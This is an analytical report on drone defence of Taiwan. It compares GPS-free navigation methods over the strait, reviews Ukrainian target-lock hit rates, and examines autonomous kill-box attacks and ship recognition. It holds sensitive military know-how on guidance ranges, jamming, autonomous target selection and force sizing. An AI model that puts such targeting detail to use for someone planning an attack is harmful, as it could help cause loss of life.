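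Open water has no fixed features that a drone could use to find its position with a camera. Pettyjohn and Campbell note that most Ukrainian drones with autonomous navigation rely on cameras, and they doubt that this method would work at sea. Thick cloud below the drone also blocks the camera's view, and at night the camera needs to be sensitive to infrared.

The method could still help at the start of the flight. A drone launched inland or from the east coast could fix its position on Taiwan's western shoreline and begin dead reckoning there, so errors from flying over land would not matter. If its route passed near the Penghu islands, about 50 km off the west coast, it could fix its position again.

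### Visual odometry

Visual odometry estimates how far a camera has moved without a map, by tracking features from one video frame to the next. *NGPS* notes that small errors in each step accumulate unless something else corrects them.

*The Coastline as a Structural Constraint* (2026) reviews tests on boats. In one, the position error grew from about 1 m near the bank to more than 20 m towards the middle of a calm river. In another, two versions of a system drifted by 209 m and 55 m over 2.5 km, or about 8% and 2% of the distance. Over 80 km, those rates would give errors of 6.7 km and 1.8 km, but the systems could not maintain them far from shore, because feature tracking quickly fails in open water, where a downward-facing camera's view is mostly moving waves.

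A camera on shore can locate a boat instead. The system in *Drone Carrier* (2025) locates a boat to within about 200 m, up to 3 km offshore. In *AUSLUN* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a drone hovering at the coast guides an uncrewed boat to a stationary vessel. Both systems are civilian. They have to send the position to the boat, so they would suit the last few kilometres, where a radio link is most likely to work.

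### Radar and laser measurements

Drones can find their position over land by matching the terrain below to a height map, but this doesn't work over the sea because the surface is flat. An altimeter measures the drone's height above the ground with radar or laser pulses, and a computer compares the hills and valleys in a series of readings with the map. Cruise missiles have used radar versions of this since the 1980s, with errors of tens of metres over uneven ground. Radar works at night and through cloud, whereas cloud can block a laser.

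Doppler radar is more useful over open water. It measures the drone's speed over the surface from the change in frequency of the returning signal, which removes most of the error caused by wind. A comparison by Muradoğlu and colleagues implies that typical Doppler radar and laser systems have an error of about 0.05% of the distance, or 40 m in 80 km. The error would probably be larger over the strait, because currents and waves move the surface that the radar measures. Even a speed error of half a metre per second would add up to only 0.8 km. But the radar has to transmit, which may reveal the drone.

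### Sighting the stars

A drone can find its position by measuring the angles of stars above the horizon. Each angle places the drone somewhere on a circle on the Earth's surface, and the circles from three stars meet at one point. The drone needs an accurate clock, a star catalogue, a clear sky and a precise measurement of which way is down. That measurement is the hard part, because an error of 1 degree moves the computed position by about 100 km and cheap autopilots can be wrong by several degrees.

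Teague and Chahl (2024), in *An Algorithm for Affordable Vision-Based GNSS-Denied Strapdown Celestial Navigation*, reduce this error by flying the drone in a full circle, so that the error points in every compass direction in turn and largely averages out. In a test on a moonless night, a drone with a 4 m wingspan found its position to within 4 km. The camera, computer and mount weigh less than 190 g, according to heise's *Drone navigates by the stars*. Heavier equipment is much more accurate. The star tracker in the SR-71, an American spy plane of the Cold War, used a stabilised telescope and kept the position error within 0.3 nautical miles (about 560 m) for up to 10 hours.

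Stars are as visible over the sea as over land, and the error in a position taken from them does not grow with the length of the flight. But the cheap version works only at night, and cloud above the drone blocks the stars. Honeywell's *Celestial Aided Navigation* advertises a system that also sights satellites and works by day. The company promises "GPS-like accuracy" but gives no figure in metres. On an 80 km flight, a position accurate to 4 km is hardly better than dead reckoning with a decent wind forecast, though it would help much more on a long flight.

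### Magnetic maps

Rocks in the Earth's crust make the magnetic field slightly stronger in some places than in others. These anomalies change very little over the years, so a drone with a sensitive magnetometer can match them to a map to find its position. Muradoğlu and colleagues put the anomalies at 10 to 100 nanotesla over a few kilometres, compared with a total field of 25,000 to 65,000 nanotesla. The aircraft's own magnetic interference can be 100 to 1,000 times stronger than the anomalies, and software has to remove it.

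Q-CTRL flew its magnetic navigation system more than 6,700 km over Australia in February 2025. On one 365 km flight, the system was off by 515 m, compared with 19.3 km for the inertial system. The company reports a best result of 22 m, but that flight used the full velocity measurement, which the airspeed sensor alone would not provide, so 515 m is a better guide to flying without satellites. At higher altitudes, with airspeed alone or with the magnetometer outside the aircraft, the error was about 2 km. Q-CTRL ran these trials itself, all over land and in a Cessna, though it says the equipment would fit on a fixed-wing drone.

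Magnetic navigation works in the dark and in cloud, and it is very hard to jam. The strait would still be a harder test than Australia. Muradoğlu and colleagues acknowledge that anomalies are often smaller over water, and that public global maps cover the oceans poorly and have a resolution of only about 3 km. Taiwan could survey its side of the strait in peacetime. The Ottawa data suggest that good maps stay useful, since the official map differed from the measured field by 3.2 nanotesla on one flight and by 3.4 on another about 18 months later. Underwater drones would have less data to navigate by, since *Towards unified Geophysical Data Requirements for Magnetic Navigation (MagNav)* (2026) finds that magnetic data from below sea level are much scarcer.

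### Signals from communication satellites

A receiver can also find its position using satellites not designed for navigation. As a satellite passes, the frequency of its signal shifts in a way that depends on where the receiver is, so a receiver that knows the satellite's orbit can calculate its own position. In 2021, an American university team led by Zaher Kassas used signals from six Starlink satellites to locate a stationary antenna to within about 8 m. A moving drone would be less accurate because it has to separate its own motion from the satellite's.

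Navigating by Starlink signals works over water, at night and in cloud. Starlink satellites fly at about 550 km, far lower than GPS satellites, so their signals arrive stronger and are harder to jam. A nearby ship could still jam them, and SpaceX can change the signals without notice.

| Method | Published or typical accuracy | Over open water | At night | In cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching images to maps | tens of metres, over land | no | with infrared | no, if cloud hides the ground |
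| Visual odometry | 2 to 8% of distance, near shore | fails quickly | with infrared | no, if cloud hides the surface |
| Terrain altimetry | tens of metres, over land | no | yes | radar only |
| Doppler radar | about 0.05% of distance | yes, less accurately | yes | yes |
| Star sighting | 4 km (light), 560 m (heavy) | yes | yes | no |
| Magnetic maps | 515 m after 365 km, over land | probably worse | yes | yes |
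| Communication satellites | 8 m, stationary antenna | yes | yes | yes |

### How accurate navigation has to be

Pettyjohn and Campbell's plan for the outer layer depends on the claim that a rough idea of the fleet's location, speed and heading is enough. They suggest that this information could come from balloons or high-altitude drones over central or eastern Taiwan, or from small underwater drones that send short messages as the ships pass.

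At 15 knots, or 7.7 m/s, the fleet moves about 12 km during the drone's 1,600-second flight. If the fleet holds its course, most of that movement is predictable, and the drone can head for where the ships should be. If the estimate of the fleet's speed is wrong by 2 knots, the ships will be about 1.6 km from where the drone expects them. The original report may also be off by 3 km, the drone's heading by 1 degree and the wind forecast by 2 m/s. Errors with separate causes partly cancel, so they are usually combined by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 5 km here. If there is instead an unmeasured 5 m/s wind, the combined error is about 9 km.

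The drone then has to detect a ship from that far away. A 150 m ship seen side-on at 10 km looks nearly twice as wide as the full Moon, so even a small camera should pick it up in clear daylight. Haze or rain can cut the camera's range to a few kilometres, and an ordinary camera picks up very little at night. Small radars like those on yachts can detect large ships at 10 km or more in any of these conditions. Pettyjohn and Campbell want small radars on the drones for homing, which would also help the drones find ships.

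Their claim therefore holds for the one-way attack drone if the report of the fleet is recent and the drone has radar or clear weather. The fleet is many kilometres across, so a drone that misses its centre may still find ships at its edge. The claim is weaker if the fleet turns, because a 90-degree turn just after launch would leave the ships about 12 km to one side of the drone's path, possibly out of its sight. Pettyjohn and Campbell allow for some searching by asking for a range of at least 300 km, which leaves fuel to loiter.

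Launching more drones would not necessarily make up for poor navigation. If a whole salvo uses the same wrong wind forecast, the wind carries every drone off course in the same direction. Average accuracy figures can hide this shared error. *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (2026) makes the general point that a low average error does not prove that an aircraft will reach its destination.

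Navigation is harder for slower craft because the fleet moves further while they travel. At 15 m/s, a drone boat takes about an hour and a half to cover 80 km, and the fleet moves 41 km in that time. A boat using its full 750 km range would be at sea for almost 14 hours, while the fleet could cross the whole strait in about six. Such boats would have to leave before anyone knew the fleet's course, or wait in an area it was likely to enter. Minelaying drones work closer to shore, but an error of even a kilometre could leave a gap in the minefield, so they would need to keep the coast in view or carry better navigation equipment.

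American drones launched from Okinawa or Guam could not rely on dead reckoning alone. Over the 600 km from Okinawa, at 50 m/s, an unmeasured 5 m/s wind would put a drone's estimated position off by 60 km, and the fleet could move more than 90 km in the same time. From Guam, the wind error would be 270 km. On flights this long, star sighting or magnetic navigation would be worth the extra cost. The drone would also need an updated report of the fleet's position on the way.

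Staying inside a kill box can also require more accurate navigation than finding a ship, especially if neutral ships are nearby. A drone that is 8 km off course may still find something to attack, but it may be well outside the area its commander approved.

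## Homing on a target that an operator has chosen

When landing craft are within 5 km of the beach, a pilot can see them and choose one. The drone therefore doesn't need to find the fleet or select a target, but it may have to fly the final seconds without a link to the pilot. For those seconds, Pettyjohn and Campbell want FPV drones and small quadcopter bombers to have terminal guidance, such as the target lock that Ukrainian companies sell. Ukraine has used target lock on a large scale since 2025. Plenty of evidence exists about how well it works, but much of it comes from the companies selling it.

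### How target lock works

Kateryna Bondar drew on dozens of interviews with military officials and drone makers for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025. VGI-9, a widely used system described in the study, shows an enlarged picture in the corner of the screen to help the pilot identify the target. Once the pilot switches on the lock, the onboard computer steers the drone to impact, even if the link drops. The pilot can still make small corrections while the link lasts.

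The computer has to track the target and steer towards it. In the simplest form of tracking, the software stores the patch of the picture that the pilot marked. In each new video frame, it searches around the old position for the area that most resembles the stored patch, and moves the mark there. A landing craft looks ten times as wide from 50 m as from 500 m, so the software has to keep replacing the stored patch with a newer one. Steering can follow the sailors' rule that if another vessel stays on the same bearing while it gets closer, the two will collide.

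Software that follows a patch of pixels does not need to identify what the patch shows, so it works on anything the pilot can mark. To make software that recognises types of object, developers train a neural network on many labelled pictures. A drone that can recognise a truck has a chance of finding it again after it has passed behind a tree, whereas a simple tracker may start following the tree. But the network recognises only what its developers trained it on. ZIR, another Ukrainian system in the CSIS study, recognises infantry, cars, trucks, artillery and tanks, but landing craft are not on the list.

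Many products combine a tracking algorithm with a neural network. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes TFL-1, a module consisting of a camera and a small computer. One algorithm tracks the target and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps updating the target's outline.

Homing on a target that an operator has chosen takes far less computing power than finding and choosing targets without a pilot. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025), which summarises an investigation by the Kyiv Independent, attributes the lack of full autonomy to the limited computers that small drones can carry. Developers in Ukraine's National Guard use the term "task-level autonomy" for functions such as target lock, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*.

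### Why drones lose contact just before impact

A small drone descends to hit its target, and on land this often puts trees, buildings or a hill between it and the pilot, who may be 10 km away. Jajcay describes pilots who flew the drone higher, pointed it at the target and hoped momentum would carry it there after they lost control. The drone also gets closer to any jammer protecting the target. Russian forces place portable jammers beside valuable equipment, and CSIS puts their range at roughly 200 to 300 m.

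A drone flying at 100 km/h covers that distance in about ten seconds, but its target can move during that time. If landing craft take ten minutes to cover the last 5 km, as Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate, they are moving at 30 km/h and travel about 80 m in ten seconds.

| Distance left when the link fails | Flight time at 100 km/h | Distance a landing craft covers in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 11 s | 90 m |
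| 500 m | 18 s | 150 m |
| 1 km | 36 s | 300 m |
| 2 km | 72 s | 600 m |

If a drone lost its link 500 m from a landing craft crossing its path and flew straight on, it could miss by 150 m. Onboard steering can help even when the link works. The CSIS study reports signal delays of two to three seconds, during which the landing craft moves 17 to 25 m and the drone 56 to 83 m.

The drone's descent matters less offshore. If nothing is in the way, an antenna 2 m above the beach has a clear line to a drone 2 m above the water out to more than 11 km. Pilots hiding in a town or a wood would still need an antenna with a view of the sea.

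Jamming matters more offshore, because nothing blocks the jammer's signal. The pilot has to mark the target while the link still works, so the lock has to work from beyond the jammer's range. TFL-1 takes over for the last 400 to 500 m, which is enough against a jammer that reaches 300 m. But over open water, a 10 W jammer on a landing craft could overpower even a frequency-hopping control link for the last 1.2 km. The drone would then fly 700 m, or 25 seconds, with neither a pilot nor a lock. VGI-9 has a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction through a jammed area. This works if the target lies beyond the jammer, but not if the jammer is on the target.

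Some systems lock on from farther away. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports that TFL-1 flies the last 500 to 1,000 m without a link. According to the CSIS study, systems that recognise their targets can lock on from 1 km on average in combat and from up to 2 km in the best conditions. *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system* also gives a range of up to 2 km, depending on the weather, but that figure is for an interceptor, whose targets often appear against a plain sky. A lock range of a little over 1 km would be a sensible minimum for Taiwan, which is at the upper end of what FPV drones achieve in Ukraine.

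### Hit rates in Ukraine

The CSIS study reports that autonomous navigation, which in the study includes terminal guidance, raises the success rate from around 10 to 20% to around 70 to 80%, so one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. It doesn't give the number of flights behind these figures. They also don't quite fit its statement that strikes become three to four times more likely to succeed, since a rise from 15% to 75% would be fivefold. Front-line operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed 10 to 15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50%. Because skill alone can triple the success rate, a fair test of target lock would have to compare the same pilots with and without it.

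The Fourth Law has slightly reduced the improvement in mission success that it claims for its module. In July 2025, the company said the module made missions two to five times as successful and added 10 to 20% to the cost (Tech.eu, *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics*, 2025). By February 2026, it was claiming two to four times the success for about 10% more (Tech.eu, *The Fourth Law secures investment to advance drone AI for Ukraine*, 2026). DroneXL (2026) cites preliminary brigade-level data in which the hit rate rose from 20% to 80%. The same article repeats a claim from The Times that jamming makes roughly 90% of Ukrainian FPV drones crash before they reach their targets. These hit rates and that crash rate cannot describe the same flights, because if 90% of the drones crashed, at most 10% could hit.

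Soldiers' reports are favourable but cover few flights. According to RBC-Ukraine, which relays an article in Le Monde, a soldier who took part in a trial of TFL-1 said that it could track a moving target from 400 m, and all of the first ten launches hit. A drone with a true hit rate of 80% would manage ten hits out of ten about one time in nine. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot called Mex describes a strike 20 km away on what looked like a Russian tank and says his team could not have hit it without the extra guidance. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video feed that Russian forces intercepted, in which a drone locks on and keeps going after it loses the signal.

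| Source | Basis | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, March 2025 | interviews with officials and makers | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| CSIS, March 2025 | operators' estimates | 10–15%; 30–50% for the best pilots | – |
| Jajcay, June 2025 | one team's records over six months | 43% of launches | – |
| Tech.eu, July 2025 | maker's claim | – | 2–5 times higher |
| Tech.eu, February 2026 | maker's claim | – | 2–4 times higher |
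| DroneXL, April 2026 | preliminary brigade data | 20% | 80% |
| RBC-Ukraine | one unit's trial | – | 10 of 10 |

Jajcay's figures allow a rough check on the larger claims. His team flew without target lock, and 43% of its launches hit the intended target and exploded. His lower figure of 20 to 30% also counts missions that the team had to decline. Enemy jamming brought down 31% of the launches, Ukrainian jamming about 3%, and interference from other drones at least another 3%. That leaves 63 of every 100 launches, of which 43, or 68%, succeeded. If target lock had saved every drone lost to jamming and interference, and those drones had done as well as the rest, the hit rate would have risen from 43% to 68%.

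This is close to the 70 to 80% in the CSIS study, so a hit rate of about 70% with guidance is believable. But 70% is only 1.6 times the rate Jajcay's team achieved without guidance. A threefold or fourfold improvement is plausible only where inexperienced pilots or heavy jamming make the starting rate very low. The calculated rate could be too high, because some of the jammed drones had probably not found their targets yet, so a lock would not have saved them. It could also be too low, because a lock prevents some of the misses that pilots make even with a good link.

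### Prices and numbers

The modules are cheap. CSIS prices The Fourth Law's module at $50 to $100, and the Kyiv Independent says it costs about $70. The company's complete drone with the module sells for $480, which Ukraine's Arms Monitor calls comparable to the price of most similar drones without one.

Drones that can home on a target chosen by an operator were rare at first. Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million it had ordered that year. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that neither Ukraine nor Russia was using such drones on a large scale. The numbers have since grown quickly. More than 50 Ukrainian units use The Fourth Law's systems, according to DroneXL, and another Ukrainian company, NORDA Dynamics, has reportedly delivered over 50,000 of its modules.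 The Kyiv Independent now describes this kind of targeting as "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones.

Ukraine's government also rewards units for using guided drones. Units earn points for confirmed kills and spend them on equipment, and Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* reports that a kill with a guided drone earns an extra point, worth about 10,000 hryvnias (roughly $230). This encourages units to adopt the guidance modules, but it may also make guided drones look more effective than they are, because crews have a reason to save them for targets they expect to destroy.

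Ukraine's Defence Ministry recorded about 105,800 drone hits in January 2026 and 257,264 in October, according to *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026). Specialists check video of each strike, so the totals are more reliable than most wartime claims. But they don't show how much target lock contributed to the increase, because they don't separate guided drones from unguided ones and Ukraine may simply have flown more drones.

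### The case against, and the reply

Jajcay thinks that NATO armies should not buy FPV drones. One sortie cost about $500 in materials, while a mortar shell costs less than $100, and most of his team's missions were against targets that another weapon had already hit. Many of the failures were unrelated to jamming, and target lock would not have prevented them. About a quarter of the drones had faults that kept them on the ground, and in around 10% of sorties the drone reached its target but the warhead did not explode.

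The Institute for the Study of War doubted how well the guidance worked. It described footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet, a larger attack drone, locked onto an armoured vehicle but swerved at the last moment into a pile of debris. It also cited a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such systems for almost two years and said in May 2025 that they were still "raw". They had trouble following moving targets, and the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise a target from 500 m. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* says that AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. It quotes the head of the Ukrainian foundation Dignitas, who thinks AI targeting works best on fixed, valuable targets.

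The journalist David Axe responds to Jajcay in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026). He accepts that Jajcay was right to be disillusioned at the time, but argues that AI terminal guidance has since "largely solved" the jamming problem. Short-range FPV drones began to receive it on a large scale in 2025. Fixed-wing drones that strike supply routes followed in 2026 and began hitting Russian convoys relentlessly that spring.

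Axe is right that the technology has spread, and the strikes on convoys suggest that it can now hit moving vehicles. The CSIS study had already reported in early 2025 that VGI-9 could hit targets moving at up to 80 km/h. But "largely solved" overstates how reliable the technology is. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, told CEPA, a Washington think tank, that trees can confuse the targeting software and that it sometimes mistakes glinting puddles for vehicles. His unit relies on the technology and thinks well of it, but its operators still have to double-check the software's suggested locks.

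### Why a lock slips

These failures happen because the software tracks whatever looks most like its stored patch, which is sometimes not the target. Smoke can hide the target long enough for something else to become the best match. The software can also drift off the target gradually. If the mark is slightly off-centre, the next stored patch contains a bit more background, and after many frames the software may be tracking the background. A poor camera makes both errors more likely, because a target only a few pixels wide has few distinguishing features. Many FPV drones still use analogue video, which is cheap and reliable but has low resolution.

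There is little public evidence about target lock over the sea. Averre lists boats among the targets Ukrainian drones have hit, but doesn't say how many were hit or how the drones found them. The effects of water on a tracker therefore have to be inferred from how it works on land.

Glare is probably the worst of these problems. If puddles can fool the software, a choppy sea in low sun could be much harder, because it glints all the way to the horizon. Most of the beaches where the PLA could land are on Taiwan's west coast, so drones flying out to meet a landing would have the sun behind them in the morning and ahead of them in the late afternoon.

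Waves change the background in every frame and can briefly hide a low hull. The white water around a moving craft may also be easier to see than the craft itself. A drone that locks onto the foam at the bow would still hit roughly the right place, but one that locks onto the wake would hit the water behind the craft.

### Landing craft as targets

A landing craft is in several ways easier to hit than a vehicle on land. It has no trees to hide behind and cannot turn sharply. A medium-sized one is roughly 30 m long, about four times the length of a tank's hull, so from the side it should look as large at 2 km as the tank does at 500 m. From the beach, however, the pilot sees the bow, which may be only 5 or 6 m wide, compared with about 3.5 m for a tank. The same comparison then gives a lock range of around 800 m, less than the 1.2 km over which a small jammer could break the link. The problem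 disappears once the craft reaches the beach, where it has to stop and unload.

Similar-looking targets are less of a problem at sea than on land. About 20 landing craft would come in together, and a drone's lock might well jump from one to another. In Ukraine that usually wastes the drone, but off Taiwan the drone would probably still hit a landing craft, though perhaps one that another team had already attacked.

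Stopping the craft is harder than hitting it. The FPV drones that Jajcay flew carried up to 1.5 kg of explosive, while Pettyjohn and Campbell expect that disabling a ship or an armoured vehicle would take several laser-guided rockets with 4 kg warheads. Target lock also doesn't place the explosive precisely. Ukrainian operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone will probably hit the tank but not necessarily its weakest point. Pettyjohn and Campbell would use larger weapons such as missiles and rockets against craft that have reached the beach, and most of the FPV drones against infantry.

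Even so, guidance could greatly reduce the number of people needed. Suppose three hits stop a landing craft, which may be optimistic. Stopping a wave of 20 would then take 60 hits. The defenders would have to launch 400 drones during the ten-minute approach at a success rate of 15% without guidance, or 80 at a rate of 75% with it. A 5 km flight lasts three minutes, so one team could fly about three drones during the approach. The defenders would therefore need around 130 teams without guidance and fewer than 30 with it. At three to six people per team, that is 400 to 800 people on one stretch of coast, compared with 80 to 160. The guidance modules for 80 drones would cost less than $6,000.

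A force of 130 teams would probably not work anyway. In the busiest parts of the Ukrainian front, Jajcay saw as many as a dozen teams compete for a handful of radio frequencies, and some waited half an hour for their turn. In good conditions, his sorties took about 15 minutes from request to strike, so Taiwanese teams would have to be ready to launch, with permission to attack, before the landing craft began their run. Drones on fibre-optic cable would relieve the crowding, but they are in short supply.

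Guidance would also make training easier. The standard Ukrainian course for FPV pilots lasts about five weeks, and Jajcay doubts that this is enough. The CSIS study reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. They still have to fly the drone within sight of the target, but they no longer need to master the last few hundred metres, where beginners are likely to miss. This would suit Taiwan, whose army depends heavily on conscripts and reservists with no combat experience.

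A small bomber has to release its bomb at the right moment instead of flying into the target. A bomb dropped from 100 m falls for about 4.5 seconds, during which a landing craft at 30 km/h moves 38 m. The Fourth Law was still testing automatic release in a laboratory when CSIS interviewed the company. Another solution is to guide the bomb itself. Militarnyi's *Firefly High-Precision Guidance Kits are Already Being Supplied to Ukrainian Units* (2026) reports that kits for converting drone-dropped bombs into precision weapons have reached the front. Without automatic release or guided bombs, bombers would be most useful once the landing craft had stopped.

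There is a strong case for putting target lock on every radio-controlled FPV drone, because it costs about a seventh as much as the drone and could plausibly raise the hit rate by half or more. The PLA could still make it less useful by landing in the dark or behind smoke. Few of the FPV drones that Jajcay saw could fly at night, and the ones that did were twice as expensive, so a night camera may cost Taiwan more than the guidance. Taiwan could test target-lock modules in peacetime against its own landing craft, on a bright day with a choppy sea and again at night.

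## Finding and choosing a ship without an operator

A target lock works only if a pilot can see the target and mark it. Nobody on Taiwan will be watching the video from a drone 60 km out, so the drone itself has to decide whether to attack a ship its sensors detect. Pettyjohn and Campbell would let it attack any ship inside a kill box. The Belfer Center report calls for weapons that recognise what they have found and adapt to the battle around them. Attacking any ship in a kill box requires a sensor that can tell a ship from the sea, while recognising targets requires software that can at least tell a destroyer from a car ferry.

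### Attacking any ship in the kill box

A commander sets the boundaries of the kill box, and usually a time limit, before launch. The drone compares its estimated position with those boundaries. Once inside, it searches with its sensors and attacks an object it identifies as a ship, without a person choosing that particular target.

Pettyjohn and Campbell would prefer drones to hit amphibious ships, destroyers and cruisers. But because Taiwan would not be able to track individual ships live, they call for weapons that "attack any ship encountered within a designated kill box". They accept that many drones will hit unimportant ships.

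Pettyjohn described a slightly more selective drone in 2024. According to The Maritime Executive's *Study*, she told a panel that ships have "fairly distinct signatures", so a one-way attack drone could identify one and attack if it was an enemy vessel, a much narrower target than any ship. The panel was discussing CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), which recommended "relatively simple autonomy" for such drones. Even this simple approach includes some recognition. The 2026 plan drops the enemy-vessel condition for most weapons but keeps a version of it under water, where drones might match a ship's magnetic field or engine noise to a stored signature.

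### What a raid might achieve

The estimate that 100 one-way attack drones and 50 Harpoon missiles would damage about ten ships comes from multiplying four probabilities by the number of weapons. Pettyjohn and Campbell took the method from a 2009 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

| Assumption | One-way attack drone | Harpoon missile |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon works | 0.5 | 0.9 |
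| It gets through the defences and hits | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It hits a new ship, not one already hit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The hit disables or sinks the ship | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Weapons fired | 100 | 50 |
| Ships damaged | 2.5 | 7.9 |

The assumed 50% reliability is pessimistic, but assuming that half of the working drones get through may be generous. The Belfer Center report notes that recent Russian and Iranian drone attacks were ineffective on their own against strong air defences. If 90% of the drones worked and only 20% of those got through, they would damage 1.8 ships, not far from the published figure. If only 50% worked and 20% of those got through, they would damage one.

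The calculation also leaves out the main reason for sending the drones, which is to help the missiles get through. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect the drones to use up interceptors and distract the crews. If that raised each missile's chance of getting through from 50% to 70%, the missiles would damage 11 ships instead of 7.9, and the three extra ships would be worth more than the drones' own hits.

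None of the four factors explicitly covers the chance that the weapons fail to find the fleet or find a decoy instead. A hit on a supply ship counts the same as a hit on an amphibious ship. The calculation's result also rises in proportion to the number of weapons, although in a larger raid more weapons would hit ships that others had already damaged.

The estimate is more useful for comparing costs. A Harpoon costs around $1.4 million, so at 6.3 missiles per ship, damaging one ship costs about $9 million. Damaging one with drones takes 40 of them, so drones are cheaper if each costs less than about $220,000. Most estimates for Shahed-type drones are far below that. Taiwan also has few missiles to spare. In 2020 the United States approved the sale of 400 coast-launched Harpoons, enough for eight such raids if all of them survived the opening bombardment.

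### Missiles that pick their own ship

Weapons have long been able to find ships on their own. A crew fires a Harpoon at a known ship, but the missile flies most of the way with its radar off. Near the ship's expected position, it turns the radar on and homes in on a ship it finds there. In one launch mode, the crew gives the missile only a direction. *A Flotilla to Support a Strategy of Offshore Control* summarises the record of more than 200 anti-ship cruise missiles fired in combat at sea, nearly all of them in coastal waters.

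Missiles that find their own targets have sometimes hit the wrong ship. In May 1982, during the Falklands War, Argentine aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at a British naval force. Clouds of chaff, strips of material that reflect radar, drew the missiles away from the warships. The missiles then hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a container ship that Britain had requisitioned, and twelve men died. The loss hurt the British badly because the ship was carrying helicopters that the landing force needed. Merchant ships in an invasion fleet can therefore be valuable targets, even when they are hit by mistake.

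A missile that finds its own target can hit the wrong ship. In December 1988, an American fighter fired a practice Harpoon on a range near Hawaii just as the *Jagvivek*, an Indian merchant ship, strayed onto it. The missile locked onto the ship instead of the intended target and killed a sailor, although it carried no explosive. The range was in effect a kill box, and the Navy had published a warning, but the ship had sailed before receiving it.

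The US Navy once had a missile much more like the drones that Pettyjohn and Campbell want. The anti-ship Tomahawk, which entered service in the 1980s, could fly more than 400 km and then search for its target with a radar seeker. A flight of that length took about half an hour, during which the intended ship could move a long way and other ships could enter the search area. The Navy withdrew the missile in the 1990s, largely because commanders could not be confident that it would find the right ship. A one-way attack drone flying at 50 m/s takes almost as long to cover 80 km, a fifth of the distance, so it has the same problem.

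Better electronics have only partly removed this difficulty. *Air-launched missile attacks on ships* (Nyland, 1979) found that confusion limited such weapons more than the defenders' ability to stop sea-skimming missiles did. Modern missiles such as the American LRASM carry sensors meant to pick a particular ship out of a group, but they cost about $3 million each, so they are not evidence that a cheap weapon can carry this technology.

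Taiwan already has a drone, the Chien Hsiang, that finds targets by homing on their radar transmissions, much like Israel's Harpy. Built by the state-run National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology, it needs no picture of the ship. An air-defence radar is strong evidence of a warship because fishing boats do not carry one. A captain can escape the drone by switching the radar off, but the ship is then less able to detect other drones. The Chien Hsiang would be less useful against landing ships, because their navigation radars resemble those on merchant ships.

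Mines are another precedent. American Quickstrike mines explode when they sense a passing vessel's signature. The Belfer Center report also describes the Hammerhead, a mine in development that would analyse the signatures of nearby ships and launch a homing torpedo at one it classed as hostile.

Recent drone attacks on ships are weaker precedents, because people chose the targets. Ukrainian operators steered their drone boats into Russian warships by video. According to Clark, a naval analyst at the Hudson Institute, the threat from drones and missiles pushed the Black Sea Fleet back to Novorossiysk, 300 km east of Crimea. Small Wars Journal's *Drone Swarm vs. US Navy Frigate* (2026) reports that the US Navy sank the retired frigate *Simpson* with aerial drones and drone boats in autumn 2025, but that centres on shore coordinated the attack. Both cases show that drones can sink ships, but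 not whether they can find and choose one alone.

### What a cheap camera changes

A simple radar seeker detects a ship as a strong echo and measures its distance, but reveals little about its shape. A camera shows the shape but doesn't measure the distance. It also transmits no signal that could give the drone away, and is cheap enough to put on thousands of drones. Cheap drones could therefore try to tell types of ship apart, which once required an expensive missile.

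Engineers set how strong an echo must be for a radar seeker to accept it, whereas a neural network that identifies ships learns its own rules from training pictures, and nobody can read those rules in advance. The network may misidentify a ship that is burning or carrying unusual deck cargo.

Pettyjohn and Campbell doubt that cameras will be enough at sea, so they want drones to carry small radars. They seem too pessimistic about using cameras just to find a ship on a clear day, but their doubt is reasonable for night, haze and rain, and for telling ships apart at long range.

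Detecting a ship takes fewer pixels than recognising what kind it is. A camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 40-degree view covers about 7.3 km of sea at a distance of 10 km, so each pixel spans about 3.8 m and a ship 30 m high from waterline to masthead is about eight pixels tall. In the 1950s the US Army researcher John Johnson tested how much detail people needed to identify military objects. In modern terms, for even odds of success they needed about two pixels across the object's smaller dimension to detect it, eight to recognise its general class and thirteen to identify its type.

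By that rule, the drone could detect the ship well beyond 10 km, tell a warship from a freighter at about 10 km, and tell one type of warship from another at about 6 km. At 50 m/s, it would cover 6 km in two minutes. Software does not recognize ships exactly as people do, and a zoom lens would increase these distances but show a smaller area at a time. Still, a drone searching for a particular type of ship has to get close, and it may have to fly past several armed ships to reach it.

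### How well software recognises ships

Programs that detect ships in pictures score well on published tests. Good ones score above 90% on SeaShips, a Chinese research collection released in 2018 with more than 31,000 pictures of six kinds of civilian vessel, including container ships, passenger ships and fishing boats. The score combines how well a program finds each ship, locates it in the picture and names its type.

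Those scores do not carry over directly to a drone above the strait. The training and test pictures came from the same fixed cameras on shore, so the programs were tested on water, light and backgrounds similar to those they were trained on. None of the six ship types is a warship. A distant ship also appears small in the picture, and on general-purpose test sets detectors often score about half as well on small objects as on large ones.

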